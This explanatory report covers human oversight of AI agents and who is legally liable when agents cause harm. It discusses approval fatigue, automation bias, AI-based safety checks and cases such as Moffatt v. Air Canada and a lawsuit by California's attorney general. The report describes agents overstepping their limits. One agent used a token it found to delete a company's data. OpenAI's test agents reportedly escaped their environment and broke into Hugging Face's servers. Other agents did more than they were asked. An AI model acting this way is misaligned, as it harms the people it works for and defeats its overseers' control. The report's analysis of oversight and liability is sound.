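If Marta approves each action, she can prevent a wrong payment, but the agent has to wait for her every time. Monitoring lets the agent work at full speed, but she has to spot a problem before it does much damage. Batch review gives her more time and lets her compare refunds with one another, but it protects the shop only if she can still cancel them. A second AI can read everything, but Marta then sees only what it passes on to her.

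### The case against relying on people

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising today's agents gradually damages the abilities people need to supervise them well. They want developers and adopters to keep human review and give reviewers much more support.

Their argument starts with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. An agent can make this worse by producing plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which means accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If Marta reads the agent's tidy explanation before she looks at the order, she is more likely to agree with it.

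Skills can also fade over months. An employee who no longer handles refunds gets worse at recognising suspicious ones, and a new employee may never learn how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, the training may reward persuasive summaries over good decisions. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

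People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to judge a search engine's results, while with an agent they have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. There is much stronger evidence that people stop paying attention than that they lose skills. The evidence for loss of skill is fairly thin, since much of it comes from self-reports and from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

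### What 1,000 approvals involve

Suppose the agent asks Marta to approve 1,000 refunds in a week, and five of them are wrong. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes her more than eight hours. If she catches 80% of the wrong refunds and stops 2% of the correct ones, she misses one wrong refund and interrupts about 20 correct ones. Only one in six of the refunds she stops is wrong, which gives her a reason to stop fewer.

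If tiredness cuts her detection rate to 20%, four of the five wrong refunds get through. The shop probably couldn't tell this from her approval rate, because she already approved about 98% of requests when alert.

Bainbridge's irony can also cancel out much of an improvement in the agent. Suppose a new version makes one wrong refund per 1,000 instead of five, but Marta relaxes and catches only 20% of wrong refunds instead of 80%. The number she misses then falls only from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000 on average.

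### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. This alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since attentive users would approve about as many. To measure detection directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

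If Marta caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, she would let more than four of the five through on average, so the example may overestimate how many errors even a tired reviewer would catch. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when they have something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check.

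Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

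### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan with the agent, reviewing the result and, less often, watching it work. They rarely watched, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks they gave agents were small and quick.

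The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. They relied on four shortcuts: treating the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming instead of reading, and trusting the agent when they knew too little to check its work. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding every line "looked legit".

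Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not laziness. They didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the one with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two aren't fully independent.

Relying on passing tests to check an agent's code is risky. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

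A shop therefore can't tell from its reviewers' confidence whether they are missing errors. Time spent was a better guide: participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but a shop shouldn't assume that last month's €4,000 mistake will keep its staff alert.

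Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the change. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, the reviewers were partly right to approve more of their code with fewer comments.

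### Which remedies help

| Remedy | Agent developer's work | Adopter's work |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | Let adopters choose which actions need approval | Set the thresholds |
| Reversible actions | Build holds, and show in each request whether the reviewer can undo the action | Review refunds before the hold ends |
| Deliberate friction | Build screens that ask for the reviewer's own answer first | Decide which cases justify the delay |
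| Rotation and breaks | Show how many requests each person has handled | Employ enough reviewers and limit their sessions |
| Training | Provide a test mode with planted errors | Keep reviewers in practice at the job itself |
| AI-assisted review | Build and test the second AI | Supply the shop's rules and keep the most serious decisions with people |

Asking for fewer approvals is probably the best place to start. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests about single actions but 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but people clearly engage more with plans. If only 30 of Marta's 1,000 refunds exceed €100, reviewing those for two minutes each takes her an hour, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would take 33. Approving a plan isn't enough, because the agent may not keep to it. Software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents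 that did more than they were asked without breaking any permission rule.

Some products also need more review than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An adopter should ask how much of a system's work needs review, as well as its success rate.

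A reviewer's mistakes do less harm when the agent's actions can be undone. The evidence comes from incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, where nobody stopped the agent but a surviving copy saved the data. With a 24-hour hold, Marta can check the smaller refunds together at the end of the day. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing in each request whether the user can undo the action, which would help reviewers decide where to concentrate.

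Deliberate friction means making the reviewer think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. Marta would enter the refund she thinks is right, and the program would hold the payment if the agent's figure differed from hers. If she had entered €40 for the lamp, the program would have held the €4,000 payment. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in which similar methods reduced overreliance on AI advice, but note that users may like such systems less.

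A clearer display may not be enough to make people reliable supervisors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error with the new display were also more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display.

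The evidence for rotation and breaks is indirect. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either measure. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught the dangerous command 17% of the time when they saw it early and 5% when they saw it later, which is a reason to keep sessions short. But breaks alone won't make approvals dependable, because even the testers who saw the command early usually missed it.

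Training should probably focus more on the job than on the AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from both. Marta could handle some complaints without the agent each week to keep her skills up.

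The shop can also plant a few wrong refunds among Marta's requests, with the payment step disabled, and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. This is the most direct way to measure what share of wrong refunds she catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. The shop should use the results only to adjust her workload, because if they count towards her review, she may stop far too many refunds to protect her score.

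AI-assisted review has the best measured results. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so also requiring their approval would have blocked almost no additional dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on the company's own data, in which the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A refund check with those rates would miss about one of the five wrong refunds, as Marta would when alert, but would interrupt only four good ones instead of 20. Because the miss rate is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Results for coding also may not carry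 over to refunds.

Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording can't influence it. It also doesn't read what the tools return, such as the lamp's price from the order lookup, so the shop could easily miss the lamp error if it copied this design unchanged. The shop would still need ordinary code that compares each refund with the price.

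In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users are better placed to judge what they agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible as long as there are few enough changes to examine properly.

### The moral crumple zone

Marta's name is in the trace next to the €4,000 refund, so she is the obvious person to blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for Marta's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the companies behind it.

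*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) shows how workers can end up answering for AI decisions they don't control. It draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. In finance, software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the refusals without knowing the reasons. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Staff also had few ways to tell the system about special circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

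In management, people rarely had to explain following the AI's schedule or recommendation, but they did have to explain departing from it. Marta could face the same pressure. If her manager questions every refund she delays but none she approves, she has little power to refuse in practice.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Lee and colleagues also studied decision-support systems, such as loan and scheduling software, not agents that issue refunds. But experiments support the idea that people blame the nearest human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had participants oversee a system in which an AI limited them to six, four, two or one intervention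 options. Participants with fewer options didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

Defenders of naming an accountable person reply that someone still has to be answerable. A September 2026 article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, discussed in *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), advises companies to name a human accountable for every decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommends that responsibility extend to the developers and the company that uses the agent. SmarterArticles objects that companies will find it far easier to name a person than to share responsibility, and that courts, regulators and newspapers will look for the named person first.

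A named owner is still useful. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different teams at OpenAI saw different warnings, and one person with authority over the whole test might have connected them. The owner should be whoever sets the agent's limits and the reviewers' workload, which in the shop is the manager, not Marta. The owner is responsible for preventing failures and explaining any that happen, but doesn't necessarily have to pay for them.

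Marta should answer only for mistakes she had the information, time and authority to stop. If the lamp refund was one of 200 requests that day, her manager gave her a job that few people can do well, and the manager should answer for the result.

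## Who is legally liable today when an agent causes harm?

When Marta approves a €4,000 refund for a €40 lamp, the shop can ask the customer to return the money, because most legal systems require people to give back what they received by mistake. If the customer has disappeared, the shop needs someone else to claim against. The agent isn't a legal person, so liability has to fall on a person or a company. Marta is an unlikely target, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause others at work, and few employees could pay much.

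The best-known rulings so far concern chatbots and screening software, not agents that move money or delete files. Lawyers therefore have to work out how far the reasoning in those rulings applies to agents.

### Four routes to compensation

| Route | What the claimant must prove | The usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the claimant, which caused a loss | Outsiders to the contract normally can't use it |
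| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and took too little care, which caused foreseeable harm | The claimant has to show what a careful company would have done |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused injury or damage | It rarely covers purely financial losses |
| Agency law | Someone acted on the defendant's behalf, within the authority the defendant gave | Only a person or company can be an agent in the legal sense |

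Suppose the agent cancels another customer's order for a desk by mistake. The shop promised to deliver the desk and didn't, so that customer can usually claim the extra cost of buying the same desk elsewhere. The customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, or even know that an agent was involved.

An agent can also commit its adopter to contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If an American shop's agent sells a $300 desk for $250, the shop will probably have to honour the price. If the agent sells it for $3, a court might release the shop, because the buyer must have known the price was a mistake.

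Negligence matters most when the claimant has no contract with the company at fault. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that a careful company would have acted differently, for example by pausing the test after the June warnings, and that doing so would have prevented the break-in.

Product liability is usually strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In many US states, however, a claimant who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable safer design was available, which is close to proving carelessness.

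In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, and whatever the agent does within its authority binds the principal. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, but the company that supplies it might be, and a federal court in California has allowed a claim on that basis.

### Adopters: Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for a little over C$1,600 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy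 ruled out applications after the journey. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

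Moffatt won without explaining how the chatbot worked or why it had made the mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without discussing any testing. In practice, this comes close to making an adopter liable for every wrong statement that a customer reasonably believes. An adopter with good test records might do better, but it would have to submit them as evidence. When Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

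The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In a mailing-list message to private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The decision also doesn't settle whether an adopter can protect itself with its terms and conditions. Air Canada tried to rely on contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defence.

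The central point should still apply to agents. If a shop is responsible for a chatbot's promise of a refund, it would be odd to excuse the shop when software under its control cancels an order. The liability of the companies that supplied the software is harder to determine.

### Vendors: Workday and Character.AI

Derek Mobley applied for jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, he alleged that the software discriminated against him and similar applicants because of race, age and disability. Rejected applicants would normally sue the employer. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Mobley argued that Workday was liable too, partly because many employers accept applications only through its platform. Workday replied that it wasn't an employment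 agency, because it didn't find workers for employers, and that it wasn't the employers' agent either.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed with the claim that it was the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over part of a traditional hiring decision, because the software rejected some applicants and recommended others. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* notes that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported this theory.

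That reasoning rests on US discrimination laws that count an employer's agents as employers, so it doesn't make every agent developer liable for the tasks its product takes over. A customer whose order was wrongly cancelled, for example, can't rely on those laws. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

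*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more helpful to people harmed by agents. A mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) summarises the main holding, that the app is a product under product liability law so far as the alleged defect lies in its design and not in the ideas it expresses. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as an extension of recent social media cases, in which courts looked at how a platform works and rejected the argument that software can't be a product.

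The distinction between design and expression should help people harmed by agents. An agent that deletes a database hasn't expressed an idea, so its developer would struggle to defend the deletion as speech. It is often hard to say whether a chatbot did harm through its design or through what it expressed, but even in the chatbot case, the court wasn't willing at that stage to accept the companies' free speech defence.

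The court also allowed the claims against Google, which hadn't built the app. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure the app depended on. If so, the court held, Google could be liable as the manufacturer of a component, as Winston & Strawn explain. A model developer whose model runs inside somebody else's agent is in a similar position, though Google's alleged role went well beyond selling access to a model. Google denied that role. Its spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

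A court ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so a decision to let a claim proceed shows only that it could succeed. The parties to *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the app's design was defective.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. This wording covers the model developer, the agent developer and the adopter.

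AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the claimant still has to win under existing law, such as California's general negligence rule. That rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and reduces a claim to the extent that the injured person was also careless. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*, late amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

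Suppose PocketOS sued Cursor, the agent developer, in California. Cursor couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to delete the volume. But it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to find a token in an unrelated file and use it this way. It could also argue that PocketOS had left the token there and kept no backup with another provider, and that Railway had carried out the deletion immediately.

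AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its agent acted by itself, but the company can still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. Although the two arguments are similar, a court can check the second against evidence of what the company had reason to expect, such as its test results, earlier incidents and customer complaints. The foreseeability argument will also get weaker, because each published case of an agent misusing a stray password makes the next one easier to foresee.

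AB 316 probably changes little in court, because the defence it bans was never strong. A company whose machine injures someone usually can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody was controlling it, and Air Canada's version of that argument failed without any special law. But the ban saves claimants from arguing the point in every case.

### The FTC chairman and the tool argument

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of AI autonomy. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, an October 2026 commentary for an association of privacy professionals, reports that Ferguson saw such language as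 an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson also thought it was too early for new laws.

*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), a training firm's article, quotes or paraphrases Ferguson as saying that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, their audit trails later showed the systems following instructions. Hennis concludes that liability falls on whoever gave the instruction, who in an adopting organisation is often a member of its own staff.

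Ferguson is right that calling an agent autonomous shouldn't excuse the company behind it. But comparing agents to tools works badly for some of the worst failures, because nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete anything or OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If liability depended on giving the instruction, a company could defend itself by showing that it never gave one. A better reason to hold these companies liable is that they put the agents to work with too much access and too few checks.

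His remarks matter mainly as a sign of what the FTC will do, since a speech doesn't change the law. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and he suggested that its power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a senior official who confirmed an industry-wide investigation five days after the speech. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement that penalised the maker of an AI writing tool because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. That position is compatible with his recent one, because customers who write fake reviews choose to deceive, whereas Hugging Face's attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

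### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or safe roads. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

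Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, which Bonta calls misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

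This argument concerns what OpenAI knew and did, so the agents' autonomy does not rebut it. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but a risky defence, because if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

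Foreseeability may be easier to prove than public nuisance. OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings supports much of the state's story. To prove public nuisance, Bonta has to show that the testing threatened the public as a whole, but the attack's main victim was a single company. To support this claim, the complaint alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. California has won a broad nuisance case before, against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint, but the harm to children's health was much easier to see in that case.

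Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change the practices he objects to, pay penalties and give up its profits from those practices. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim. US hacking law may not provide one. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who pointed out that the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on purpose, but they aren't persons, and no person at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to. A negligence claim looks more promising because it doesn't require intent.

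### Europe's new product liability rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market from that date, while the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The revised directive explicitly treats software as a product and, as Hennis notes, counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. They are liable for harm from a defective product even if they took reasonable care.

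A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Courts have to consider its foreseeable uses, how it interacts with other products, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after its release. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects in updates it controls, so an agent developer can't avoid liability just because the agent was safe when it was sold.

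Suppose someone buys an agent to tidy the files on a home computer, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photos. The owner has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but has no access to the developer's records. The directive helps in three ways:

- If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
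- The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the owner shows that they are likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak in the case of the deleted photos, because destructive deletions by agents are well documented. It could be stronger for a kind of failure that no tester had seen.

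The owner may also be able to sue the model developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive makes its importer or authorised representative in the EU liable as well. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Volunteers who release open-source software outside any commercial activity don't count as manufacturers. This probably protects many contributors to OpenClaw, but it doesn't protect a company that sells a product built on it.

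These rules would not help PocketOS. The directive gives a right to compensation only to human beings, and PocketOS is a company. It also covers the loss of data only if nobody used the data for work, and PocketOS's bookings were business records. Data used for both work and personal purposes is excluded too, although physical property used for both is covered. A freelancer who keeps family photos and invoices on one laptop could claim for a ruined laptop and the lost photos, but not for the invoices.

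The directive also wouldn't help the travellers who arrived to find no record of their car bookings. It protects natural persons like them, but only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. Unless they were injured or lost property, they lost only time and money, and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. Discrimination doesn't either, so a European in Mobley's position would need a different law. Even the owner of the deleted photos might recover nothing if a free backup existed.

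Hennis argues that European law reaches the same result as Ferguson, with liability following control. That is roughly true of the EU's AI Act, which gives separate duties to developers and adopters, but less true of the directive. Under the directive, the developer is liable if the product was defective, even though the owner of the home computer gave the instruction to tidy the files. An adopter doesn't become an agent's manufacturer merely by giving it a bad instruction, so anyone that adopter harms has to rely on contract or negligence.

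In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such negligence claims easier for both companies and individuals. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure rule might not have helped PocketOS, because a coding agent usually isn't a high-risk system, but without the directive, European firms' negligence claims still depend on their own country's law.

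### When nobody may have to pay

Many losses from agents are purely financial, such as a wrong payment, a missed booking or a day of repair work. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for these losses in negligence claims, partly because one careless act can cost thousands of people money. German law, for example, generally provides compensation for careless damage to someone's health or property but not for a loss of money alone. American courts often apply a similar rule, and they also tend to reject product liability claims for purely financial losses.

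Moffatt's loss was purely financial too, but there is an established exception for careless statements when the speaker and listener have a close enough relationship. The rental firms in the PocketOS case would find it harder to use that exception against Cursor or Railway, because neither company had told them anything. They could sue PocketOS under their contracts, and PocketOS could then try to recover from its suppliers. If PocketOS had gone bankrupt, the rental firms might have had no realistic claim against anyone. They could argue that deleting their data damaged their property, but courts disagree on whether data counts as property.

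Claims are harder still when several agents interact. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers an agent that passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Nobody chose this combination in advance. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts, so a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product it never saw. Agency law is similarly difficult to apply because no person authorised each step.

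Srinivasan adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the right to blame the AI. On a plain reading, all three do, since each developed or used a system involved in the harm. The bigger problem is that each can still blame the other two, because AB 316 lets defendants present evidence that others were at fault. Joint liability would reduce this problem by letting the claimant collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. The Product Liability Directive provides for it where several companies are liable for the same damage, but the claimant still has to show that at least one of them is liable.

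Srinivasan considers missing records the central problem. Without a full trace of the lamp refund, for example, the shop could hardly prove a claim against the agent developer. American courts can order the other side to hand over such records, but not to produce a trace it never made. The cost of a claim can also exceed the loss. Moffatt recovered C$812.02 without a lawyer because the case depended on a screenshot. A shop that had to pay an expert to examine a language model would spend more than €4,000 long before the hearing.

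Model developers are probably the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for them. Developers usually have no contract with the person harmed, and they can blame the instructions, tools and permissions that other companies added. The ruling against Google in *Garcia* shows that a supplier of underlying technology can't count on an early dismissal, but that case concerned a death. A claimant who has lost only money would have a much weaker case.

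## Who should bear the cost of failures?

Under current law, many people harmed by an agent have to bear the loss themselves, either because it is purely financial or because they can't prove who was at fault. Whether that should change matters especially in the United States, where the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

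Making a company pay for a failure can compensate the person harmed and give companies a reason to prevent the next one. But the company best able to pay compensation isn't always the one best able to prevent failures.

### Developers

Developers choose an agent's design, training data and safeguards. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that this generally makes them the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. They can also spread the expense across all their customers through the price. Because agents are opaque, hardly anyone else can find or repair a defect. In the €4,000 lamp refund case, correcting one tool description would have protected every shop using the product.

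There is also an argument from fairness. *Determining responsibility for agentic AI*, a policy brief from the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, argues that developers should answer for the technology they profit from, and that users should not bear the costs, as they do now. A longer paper from the same organisation, *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025), recommends also making service providers such as Amazon liable, because they are often best placed to pay compensation. That is a good reason to let injured people claim from them, but a company that can afford compensation can't necessarily prevent the failure.

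In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, goes further and argues that developers of the most advanced AI should have to pay for any injuries it causes, however careful they were. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep a tiger this way, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

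The main objection to making developers pay is that they don't control how customers use their products. If the developer always paid, a shop could give its agent access to the whole bank account and skip the testing at the developer's expense. Careful shops would then pay higher prices to cover the careless ones' losses.

### Adopters and users

Adopters choose the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision, and they keep the savings when an agent replaces staff. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, points out that a contract signed by a company's human agent binds the company. If businesses could escape liability for a mistake because an AI made it rather than a person, that alone would give them a reason to replace people with AI.

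This is a convincing reason not to treat the shop more leniently than if Marta had made the mistake alone, but it doesn't follow that the shop should bear the whole loss in the end. A shop can choose and train its employees, but it can't inspect a language model. If the shop always pays, the developer also has less reason to fix the defect.

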